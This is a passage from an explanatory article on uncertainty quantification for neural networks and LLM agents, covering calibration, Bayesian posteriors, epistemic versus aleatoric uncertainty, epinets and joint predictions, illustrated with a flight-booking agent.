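# Uncertainty quantification for sequential decision-making and interactive AI agents

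## From single predictions to agents that act

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with how far to trust a prediction. A weather service does this when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and a medical model does it when it returns a range for a patient's blood pressure instead of one number. Researchers have built several families of methods for neural networks. Most were developed for tasks in which the network receives an input and gives an answer, someone compares the answer with the truth, and the network's answers don't affect which input comes next.

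Agents break that pattern. An agent is a system that acts repeatedly in some environment and receives something back each time. It may be a program learning a game, a robot, or a large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) that can search files, call software tools and message people. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, collected a core set of 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and found almost nothing on agents from before 2024, but many papers from 2025 and 2026. Most research still concerns single answers. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, object that such methods assume a static system that receives no new information after the opening prompt.

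### What a network's probability means

An image classifier computes a raw score for each label. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. If the scores are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, label $k$ receives $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Practitioners usually read the largest number as the network's confidence, so an output of 0.90 for "cat", 0.07 for "dog" and 0.03 for "fox" looks like a 90% probability that the picture shows a cat. A language model also uses softmax, applied to scores for word fragments, when it picks what to write next. It can also write "I am 90% sure" in its answer, but that number is itself generated text.

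The softmax calculation does not ensure that the network is right 90% of the time when it outputs 0.90. It produces numbers that sum to one from any scores, including those of an untrained network. Doubling every raw score in the example leaves the answer as "cat" but raises the 0.90 to 0.99. Training pushes the numbers towards accurate probabilities, because the usual objective penalises confident mistakes. But it does so on the training examples, which a large network can fit almost perfectly. The network may then be just as confident on new pictures, where it is wrong more often.

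Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) drew wide attention to poor calibration in neural networks. The average confidence of a ResNet, then a modern image classifier, was well above its accuracy, while the older and less accurate LeNet had confidence close to its accuracy. Better networks are not always worse calibrated, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the most recent classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that architecture was a major factor. A network's calibration therefore has to be checked against outcomes, and the result applies only to data similar to the data used in the check. This limit is a problem for agents, which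 can encounter different data as they act.

### A flight-booking agent

An agent that books flights can, at each step, query a database of flights and fares, ask the user a question, or buy a nonrefundable ticket. Suppose the user starts with "Get me to New York on Friday."

Oh and colleagues use much the same example, and test versions of it exist. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. The agent can read or change the database only through software calls, and a second language model plays the customer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) uses the benchmark's successor and has the customer open with one to three sentences, such as "I need to cancel a booking", that leave out the account details and the conditions for success, so the agent has to obtain them.

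Real bookings have the same gap between request and commitment. "It can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close," the technology chief of the travel company Travelport told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*. Mills gives the example of a request to book "within company policy", which doesn't specify whose policy applies or which restrictions come with it. On 11 November 2026, United banned AI agents from making reservations on travellers' behalf, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

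Before the agent looks anything up, it needs some starting view of what the user wants. Suppose that 30% of customers who write "New York" need JFK airport in particular, perhaps for a connection, and that the other 70% will take any airport. Those starting probabilities are the prior. The agent now queries the user's record and finds that the last trip went through JFK. Say 90% of the customers who need JFK have such a record, and 30% of the flexible ones. Out of 100 customers, 27 need JFK and have the record, while 21 are flexible and have it. The probability that this user needs JFK is therefore 27/48, or about 56%. That is the posterior: the probabilities after the data have come in. Bayes' rule gives the general form,

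$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is whatever is unknown, $D$ is the data, $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data if $\theta$ were true. In this example $\theta$ is a fact about the user. In much of the literature on neural networks it is the network's own weights, and the posterior then runs over possible networks. Either way the result is only as good as its inputs. If the true share of flexible customers with a JFK record is 60% and not 30%, the 56% is wrong, however carefully the agent did the sum.

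The history is everything the agent has done and observed up to the present step. In the notation of Lin and colleagues it is $h_t = (s_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$, where $s_0$ is the starting situation, each $a$ an action and each $o$ the observation that came back. The trajectory, $\tau$, is the whole sequence for one attempt at the task, from the opening message to the ticket (or to the agent giving up). A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action from the history; $\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})$ is the probability that it picks $a_t$ after seeing $h_{t-1}$. "Book if one reading of the request has a posterior above 95%, otherwise ask" is a policy. So is whatever a language model does when it receives the conversation so far. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes as far as treating agent and policy as the same thing. (In τ-bench the word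 also means the airline's rulebook, which is something else.)

These pieces combine into one formula. Oh and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product over steps, which in the notation above comes to

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\, P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t).$$

Each step contributes two factors, the probability of the agent's action and the probability of the environment's response. A classifier takes only one step, and the response to it doesn't matter. Its inputs are drawn from $P(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the classifier. When an agent takes several steps, changing its policy also changes the distribution of its later observations.

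### Four ways in which acting differs from predicting

**The agent selects its data.** A classifier's test images are fixed before it runs, but the booking agent's data are replies to the queries it chose to make. If it never searches for flights to Newark, it learns nothing about Newark fares. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that when future observations depend on earlier actions, they violate the standard statistical learning assumption that data points are independent draws from one fixed source.

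Early results also determine how much more data an agent collects, which can bias its estimates in a less obvious way. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) considers a learner that takes ten further samples after a good start and only one after a bad start. For example, an agent might be estimating the fares of an airline whose prices equal the market average in the long run. Its first search is equally likely to find a fare 100 dollars below the market or 100 dollars above it. After a cheap first fare, the agent searches ten more times, the later fares average out to the market price, and its overall average ends about 9 dollars below the market. After an expensive first fare, it searches once more and stops, with an average 50 dollars above the market. Across the two cases, the agent overestimates the airline's fares by about 20 dollars on average, even though it read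 every fare correctly. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never again sat on even a cold one. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that plain averages are too pessimistic under a broad class of such collection rules. Analyzing the same data differently can reduce the bias.

**An agent's errors at different steps depend on each other.** A classifier, by contrast, is no more likely to mislabel one photograph because it mislabeled the last. Suppose a user meant Friday of next week and the agent took it to be this Friday. The search returns real flights, and the agent compares their fares correctly and picks a sensible connection. Each step looks right in isolation, but all of them are wrong because the agent misunderstood the date. Lin and colleagues describe this hazard in tool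 use generally, where a plausible but incorrect input can produce a valid-looking result that the agent then treats as correct.

Dependence between steps can also help the agent. If it reads the date back to the user and the user corrects it, the later steps all use the right date. In both cases, the error rates of the individual steps (marginal predictions) are not enough to determine how often the whole booking succeeds. That requires a joint prediction, which covers the steps together and includes how they depend on each other. Such a prediction is also hard to check, because the traveller may not discover a wrong date until they are at the airport.

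**Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate.** Suppose two flights are each worth exactly 300 dollars to a traveller, after accounting for price, timing and the risk of delay. The agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50 dollars too high or 50 too low, independently of the other, so neither estimate is biased. The agent books the flight with the higher estimate. That estimate is 350 dollars three times in four, when at least one estimate is too high, and 250 otherwise. It averages 325, which is 25 dollars more than the flight is worth. With five such flights, the average overestimate is about 47 dollars.

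Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the act of choosing produces it even when the estimates are unbiased. Someone who only reports the value of both flights does not suffer from it. Repetition helps to some extent, because an agent that keeps booking an overrated airline will discover its mistake. But it will not discover that it underrated an airline it never tried, and if a ticket is non-refundable, it learns of the mistake only after spending the money.

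**Actions and forecasts can change the outcome.** Booking the last cheap seat removes it for the next customer. Asking "Would a morning flight suit you?" may give the user the idea of a morning flight. Forecasts can also change the outcome if people react to them. Suppose the agent tells the user that it has only a 40% chance of having understood the request. In response, the user spells out the date and the airport, and the booking succeeds. This success doesn't show that the 40% was wrong, because the forecast described what would have happened if nobody had heard it.

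Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. The concern is much older than AI agents. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would affect the economy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this influence can make a prediction inaccurate or produce "self-fulfilling prophecies". A traffic forecast, for example, can make itself wrong when drivers avoid the road with the predicted jam. An agent that sent thousands of travellers to the same cheap flight could similarly raise its fare.

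### Valid estimates and useful ones

The validity of an uncertainty estimate is easily confused with its usefulness. An estimate is valid if its probabilities match what happens, or if a guarantee attached to it holds. It is useful if whoever acts on it gets better results. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made this distinction in meteorology, separating a forecast's quality, its match with the observations, from its value, the benefit to people who use it to make decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote his statement that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value."

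An uncertainty estimate can be valid without being useful. If the booking agent succeeds on 70% of requests and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which bookings to check. A method that returns a set of flights guaranteed to include the right one can meet that guarantee by returning every flight in the database. The problem is worse when forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that one can always find forecasts that shape outcomes and remain calibrated, but adds that these are "not always desirable". For example, an agent would be calibrated if it forecast a 20% chance of success and then booked so carelessly that it failed 80% of the time.

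Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when they are invalid. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence in bookings that succeed 80% of the time and 90% confidence in bookings that succeed 40% of the time. Both numbers are far too high, but a user who checks every booking rated below 95% will still catch most of the failures, because the agent ranks the bookings correctly. Similarly, a method may still work after it loses its guarantee. Guarantees usually depend on a condition, such as new cases resembling old ones in some precise sense, and an agent's own behaviour may break that condition. Only testing the method in use can then show whether it still works.

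Even a valid and informative probability does not determine what an agent should do. Suppose the agent puts a 10% chance on having the wrong date. If the ticket costs 400 dollars and is non-refundable, booking now carries an expected loss of 40 dollars, so it is well worth asking the user a short question first. If the airline would change the date for 10 dollars, the expected loss is one dollar, and most users would rather the agent booked without asking. Lin and colleagues make the same point by comparing an agent that opens the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with one that emails the wrong person, which may not be.

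## Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance

A booking agent may be unsure of a fare because it hasn't searched for it yet. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more information could reduce it. The agent may also be unsure whether Friday's flight will leave on time, because that depends on weather and breakdowns that haven't happened yet. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance and would remain even if the agent knew exactly how often such flights run late. The words mean "relating to knowledge" and "relating to chance", as Bickford Smith and colleagues note in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

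The difference affects what an agent should do next. A search will remove the doubt about the fare, but the agent can only plan for a possible delay, for example by leaving more time for a connection.

### Splitting the total

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with probability 0.9 has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

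Suppose the data leave several models possible, each with some posterior probability. Write $\theta$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $y$ for the outcome. The total entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big]}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x)}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

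The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The part due to chance is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between outcome and model, which is how much learning the right model would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

Suppose two equally probable models give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty, measured by entropy, is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the part due to chance. The remaining 0.53 bits come from not knowing which model is right. The average would be the same in two other cases with a different split. The whole bit would be due to chance if both models gave 0.5, and to ignorance if one gave 1 and the other 0.

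New data reduce only the uncertainty from ignorance. If the event happens once, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 0.9 model from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted probability for the next occasion becomes 0.82. The total uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits. Chance still accounts for 0.47 bits, but ignorance now accounts for only 0.21, which would approach zero with many more observations.

The result depends on which models go into the average. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, and Lin and colleagues point out that one model gives no disagreement to measure. The formula then assigns all its uncertainty to chance, even when the real cause is a fact missing from its training. An ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks, can disagree, but Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, stress that the ignorance term for $M$ networks cannot exceed $\log M$,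 which is 2.3 bits for five networks. The term can also be far too low. If all five networks are confidently wrong in the same way about an unfamiliar input, they agree, and the term is close to zero.

### Two coins

A single prediction can't tell ignorance from chance. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another always lands the same way, but nobody has seen which. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both. The difference appears only in the joint prediction for two tosses:

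| Outcome of two tosses | Fair coin | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0 |

Seeing the first toss of the fair coin doesn't change the prediction for the second, but seeing the first toss of the other coin reveals the result of every later toss. A joint prediction shows whether uncertainty is reducible because it contains what the forecaster would predict after seeing some of the outcomes.

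*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses these coins to show why decisions need joint predictions. Suppose a player receives a dollar for each head and may choose either coin on each of ten tosses. Always tossing the fair coin earns 5 dollars on average, but it is better to start with the other coin. If it lands heads, the player keeps tossing it and earns 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the player switches to the fair coin and expects 4.50 dollars from the nine remaining tosses. This plan earns 7.25 dollars on average. A player who knew only that each coin had a 1/2 chance of heads would have no reason to prefer it.

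Agents face the same problem with unreliable software. Suppose half of all calls to a fare-search tool fail. If each call fails independently, an agent whose first call failed should try again. But the failure rate could also be 50% because the tool is either up or down for the whole day, in which case trying again that day is pointless.

Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, proved that good performance requires accurate joint predictions in a broad class of decision problems. These include sequential prediction and bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that some forecasters with nearly perfect marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random guessing in certain problems. A second theorem in the paper shows that nearly perfect joint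 predictions always support nearly optimal choices. This theorem covers only problems where the payoff depends on an action and a set of outcomes that the action does not change, a limit that matters for agents.

### Epistemic neural networks

An ordinary classifier gives only marginal predictions. Multiplying them produces a joint prediction, but one that treats every outcome as independent, as if all coins were fair. Osband and colleagues proposed adding a second input, the epistemic index $z$, which is drawn at random from a fixed distribution $P_Z$. For $n$ inputs, the joint prediction is

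$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int P_Z(dz) \prod_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_\theta(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}.$$

The formula uses the same $z$ for all $n$ predictions, then averages over $z$. For the coin that always lands the same way, the network could output heads whenever $z$ is positive and tails whenever it is negative. Averaged over $z$, one toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, and two tosses have a 1/2 chance of two heads. If the output does not vary with $z$, the formula reduces to multiplying the marginal predictions. An ensemble also fits this description, with $z$ as the index of the member.

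Large ensembles are expensive, so the same paper introduced the epinet, a small network attached to an existing one:

$$f_\theta(x, z) = \mu(x) + \sigma^{L}(\phi(x), z) + \sigma^{P}(\phi(x), z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the output of the original network, and $\phi(x)$ is a set of its internal features, such as its last hidden layer. $\sigma^P$ is a network with fixed random weights, which makes the output vary with $z$ from the start. Training adjusts $\sigma^L$ to cancel that variation where the data determine the answer. Where there are few data, much of the variation remains, and it serves as the measure of ignorance.

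The training uses an ordinary marginal loss, which doesn't obviously lead to good joint predictions. Osband and colleagues proved that it does for a linear model with Gaussian noise, as the number of dimensions of $z$ grows. For large networks, the evidence is experimental. On the image collection ImageNet, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, using fewer parameters than two of those classifiers. Its marginal predictions were about as good as without the epinet. The test needed a special way of choosing images, because a joint score on uniformly drawn images may need to cover very many at once to reveal anything that the marginal score does not.

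### The Neural Testbed

The *Neural Testbed* was an early attempt to measure both kinds of prediction under controlled conditions. Each problem had two-dimensional inputs and two classes, and a randomly generated network with two hidden layers of 50 units set the true probabilities. Osband and colleagues varied the noise over three levels and the training set from 1 to 1,000 examples. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compute how far each method's predictions were from them, for one label at a time and for ten labels jointly. Lower losses are better:

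| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with fixed random prior networks | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Every method except the single network approximates a posterior over networks. All the methods have nearly the same marginal loss, shown in the first column. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss is roughly ten times its marginal loss. Ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop, all popular methods at the time, had no better joint loss. Adding fixed random networks to the ensemble members cut the joint loss by a quarter without changing the marginal loss.

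The team then tested the methods on a bandit problem with 1,000 possible actions and 50,000 steps. Each method supplied a posterior for Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. The team left out stochastic-gradient MCMC because it was far too slow. Methods with better joint predictions lost less reward, while the quality of marginal predictions had no significant correlation with lost reward. The ranking on joint predictions held up when the problems came from networks with other widths and activation functions. However, these were toy problems generated by networks much like the ones being tested, and the researchers had tuned every method partly on the joint score. The results are good evidence that marginal scores can miss something decisions depend on, but weaker evidence about which method to use on a large model.

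*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025), from the drug company Terray Therapeutics, applied epinets to a more practical problem, choosing which molecules to test in batches. Joint predictions matter here because similar molecules may all fail for the same reason, so a good batch should be varied. The team searched 46,000 compounds for inhibitors of EGFR, a target of several cancer drugs, choosing 25 in each of 50 rounds. The best epinet found a compound as potent as the best one found by a greedy strategy, which takes the 25 highest estimates, in about a fifth as many rounds. On a scale where 1 is the most potent compound available, the epinet's ten best finds averaged 0.913, against 0.869 for the greedy strategy and 0.830 for random choice.

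That comparison changes both the model and the rule for choosing a batch, so it can't show how much the joint predictions contributed. Comparing different epinets is more informative. In a preliminary test on synthetic functions, versions with different prior networks had almost equal marginal loss but different joint loss, and the version with the best joint loss also found the most potent compounds. Its advantage over the simplest epinet was modest, at 0.913 to 0.897. The compound search may also have favoured it, because most of the compounds were decoys whose potencies came from the same type of random function that the team had used to pretrain its prior network. All measurements existed in advance, so no laboratory work depended on the choices.

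### The case against two kinds

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric is too limited for language-model agents. They say that the definitions of the two kinds contradict each other, that estimates of them barely differ in practice, and that the boundary between them disappears once an agent can ask questions.

Their example of contradictory definitions is a coin that always lands the same way. A learner has concluded that the probability of heads is either 0 or 1, with equal belief in each. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, as in the entropy formula, it is at its maximum of 1 bit. If it means the number of models still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many. Under this second definition, uncertainty is highest when belief is spread evenly over all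 probabilities from 0 to 1, but the entropy formula gives that belief only 0.28 bits. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by the distance from the training data, so under their definition the learner's uncertainty can't be determined without knowing where those data were.

Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never remove the remaining error, so some researchers count it as aleatoric. Others object that a curved model would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a practitioner who labels the error aleatoric may never try a better model.

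These conflicts show that "epistemic uncertainty" names several quantities, each of which can be useful for a different question. Mutual information measures how much one toss would reveal about the coin's bias, and here one toss would settle it. Under the evenly spread belief, one toss reveals little, and finding the bias would take many tosses. A learner might reasonably want to know both how much one toss would reveal and how many tosses are needed to find the bias. If a paper reports a single "epistemic" score without defining it, readers cannot tell which quantity it measured.

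The evidence on whether the two estimates overlap comes mainly from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). They applied the entropy formula to twelve methods on ImageNet and compared how the estimates of uncertainty from ignorance and from chance ranked the images. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999 and conclude that the estimates capture the same thing.

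Some correlation is expected because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images, so uncertainty from ignorance is also higher for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates with a correlation of only 0.15, by combining an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate detector of unfamiliar images. The detector had been trained on the same kind of distorted images used in the test, however, and it lost its advantage when the distortion was stronger. The near-perfect correlations therefore seem to be a fault of the formula as applied to these networks, and they don't show that ignorance and chance always go together.

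*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with data for which the true values of both parts are known. It took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known random functions with known noise. For most methods, the correlation between the estimates of the two parts was between 0.33 and 0.57, while the correlation between the true values was 0.42. One method reached 1.00. Most methods' estimates therefore overlapped much less than in the image experiments, but the tests covered only numerical outcomes, not classification. Separate estimates can still be inaccurate. The correlation between estimated and true ignorance ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, even when ignorance included the error of the deployed predictor.

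Kirchhof and colleagues anticipate the objection that bad estimates are to blame. They cite work showing that, even for a simple linear model, the width of a prediction interval is not a simple sum of noise and estimation error. A learner that doesn't know which process produced the data may also not know how noisy that process is. Both points count against an exact split between the two kinds of uncertainty, but a rough split is enough for an agent that only has to decide whether to search.

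The strongest part of the objection is that whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what the agent can do. In the booking example, the probability that the user needed JFK was 56%. If the agent can ask, this uncertainty is reducible. If the user is on a plane and the fare expires in five minutes, the agent has to treat it as chance, even though nothing about the user or the model has changed. Kirchhof and colleagues take the argument from engineering, where Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that the labels only mark which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

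Bickford Smith and colleagues turn this dependence into a definition. They measure uncertainty by $h$, the loss a decision-maker expects from the best action under its present beliefs. If the action is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic, $h$ is entropy. If it is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, $h$ is variance. For a policy $\pi$ that determines which data to collect, the reducible part is

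$$\text{reducible}(\pi) = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[h[p_\infty]\big],$$

where $p_n$ is the present belief and $p_\infty$ is the belief after unlimited further data. For the JFK question, $h$ measured as entropy is 0.99 bits. A policy that asks the user can remove all of it, assuming a clear and truthful answer. A policy that only rereads the same travel record can remove none. The choice of loss matters as well. If the cheapest suitable flight goes to JFK anyway, the agent loses nothing by booking it, and $h$ for the booking decision is zero despite the 0.99 bits.

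Reducible uncertainty is well defined only once we specify the decision, the learning method and the available ways of collecting data. A real agent cannot collect unlimited data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction in uncertainty from a limited amount instead. The entropy formula gives only a rough estimate of the reduction from unlimited data, and in their experiments it could be far off even in very simple models.

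### What remains useful

Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric", but they ask authors to say exactly what they mean by them and what they will use the estimates for. In a section on opposing views, they agree that the terms convey the rough purpose of a method, and that the distinction still matters in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next. The last point has support from Bickford Smith and colleagues, who found that choosing examples by mutual information produced better models than choosing them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of long-run gains.

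Lin and colleagues give a more practical reason for keeping some distinction, which is that different causes of uncertainty call for different actions. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If the agent lacks a fact, it should look it up or hand the task to someone else. The agent can't choose between these actions from a single confidence of 60%. Lin and colleagues cite some evidence that language models contain the information needed to separate these cases. In experiments, small classifiers reading a model's internal activity could distinguish questions nobody can answer from questions a larger model could answer.

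Lin and colleagues class an ambiguous request as aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, yet they recommend asking a question that would reduce it. The old labels therefore fit their advice badly. It is more useful for an agent to record whether the user, a database or nothing at all could resolve the uncertainty.

### Where else an agent's uncertainty comes from

Some researchers respond to these problems by adding categories. Aldomà and colleagues propose "domain" uncertainty, about whether an input resembles the training data at all. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then mixed in photographs of house numbers. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the familiar images. A separate model of which inputs are normal, $p(x)$, is their proposed remedy. (They call its product with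 the usual prediction, $p(x, y)$, a "joint distribution", but it covers an input and its label and not several outcomes.)

Lin and colleagues add three sources that arise from acting. Applied to flight booking, their full list of five looks like this:

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | "New York" could mean several airports | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model has never seen a new baggage rule | Look it up, or hand over |
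| Tools and environment | Two fare searches contradict each other | Search again, or check another source |
| Accumulated error | A misread date affects every later search | Go back and replan |
| Other agents | A second agent repeats the first one's mistake | Weigh the claims, keep dissenting views |

Uncertainty enters at each of these places, and each can involve both ignorance and chance. For example, a stale fare is noise when the agent reads it, but a second query may correct it.

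Agreement between agents raises the same difficulty as the two coins. Suppose two agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and both say that a ticket is refundable. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their shared answer is about 94% likely to be correct. If they share the same training and always make the same mistakes, the answer is still 80% likely to be correct.

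## How neural networks approximate a Bayesian posterior

In a neural network, every setting of the weights is a different model, so the posterior needed to measure ignorance runs over the weights. For a setting $w$ and training data $D$, Bayes' rule reads:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The prior $p(w)$ is usually a Gaussian (a bell curve) around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting, typically near the peak of this posterior. A Bayesian prediction averages over all settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

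$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The sum on the right replaces the integral with $M$ settings drawn from the posterior.

Neither integral has an exact formula for a neural network, and trying every setting of the weights is infeasible. Two values for each of a thousand weights already make about $10^{301}$ combinations. Sampling is possible but takes an enormous amount of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and uses the whole training set at every step. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps. The full run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training takes a few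 hundred. Separate runs still produced different distributions for some weights, although their predictions mostly matched. Practical methods all use less computation than this and approximate the posterior more roughly.

### Fitting a distribution around one solution

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian, $\mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$, around the weights $w^*$ of a trained network. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the negative log posterior at $w^*$, so a weight gets a wide distribution if large changes to it barely affect the fit. The method needs no retraining, but $H$ has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so practitioners keep only its diagonal or some blocks. The Gaussian covers only one peak of the posterior and leaves out every other solution, which tends to make the uncertainty too small. Its width is set by the curvature at that peak, and can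 be too large or too small if the posterior isn't shaped like a Gaussian further out.

Variational inference instead picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior, $\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)]$. Usually each weight gets an independent Gaussian, and training adjusts its mean and width. Storing both doubles the number of parameters. The divergence penalises $q$ heavily for including improbable weights but only lightly for omitting probable ones, so $q$ is usually too narrow.

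An approximate posterior that ignores correlations between weights understates the largest uncertainties and can exaggerate small ones. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) gives the covariance of the best independent approximation to a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma$ as $\mathrm{Diag}(\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}$. Suppose that two weights each have variance 1 under the true posterior and their correlation is 0.9. The approximation sets both variances to 0.19. A prediction that depends on the sum of the weights then has a variance of 0.38 instead of 3.8, and one that depends on their difference has a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2.

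Monte Carlo dropout is easier to add to an existing network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off each neuron with some probability on every pass. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input many times, and treats the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Researchers have interpreted this as a form of variational inference. The method stores only one network but needs many passes per prediction.

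Dropout's weakness is that the spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the designer sets. Suppose an output depends on a single neuron that contributes 2. With a dropout rate of one half and the usual rescaling, the output is 0 or 4, equally often, whether the network learned that 2 from ten examples or ten million. The spread can therefore be too wide when the data determine the output well, and too narrow when they don't.

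### Sampling cheaply, or only in the last layer

Stochastic-gradient sampling turns training itself into a sampler. Its simplest version, Langevin dynamics, repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\, \hat g(w) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\, \eta,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the log posterior, estimated from a small batch of data, and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the weights would settle near a peak. With it, they keep wandering, and snapshots along the way serve as posterior samples. Izmailov and colleagues ran this for 10,000 passes through the data and kept 900 snapshots, which is far cheaper than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but still many times the cost of ordinary training. The method is exact only as the step size $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. At practical step sizes, the randomness of the batches tends to spread the samples too widely, while a run that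 stays near one solution makes them too similar.

A Bayesian last layer restricts the problem to a part that has an exact answer. The network turns each input into a list of features $z$, and a Bayesian linear regression predicts the outcome from them. If $Z$ holds the features of all the training inputs, the weights of the regression have the posterior

$$\beta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \Sigma Z^\top y,$$

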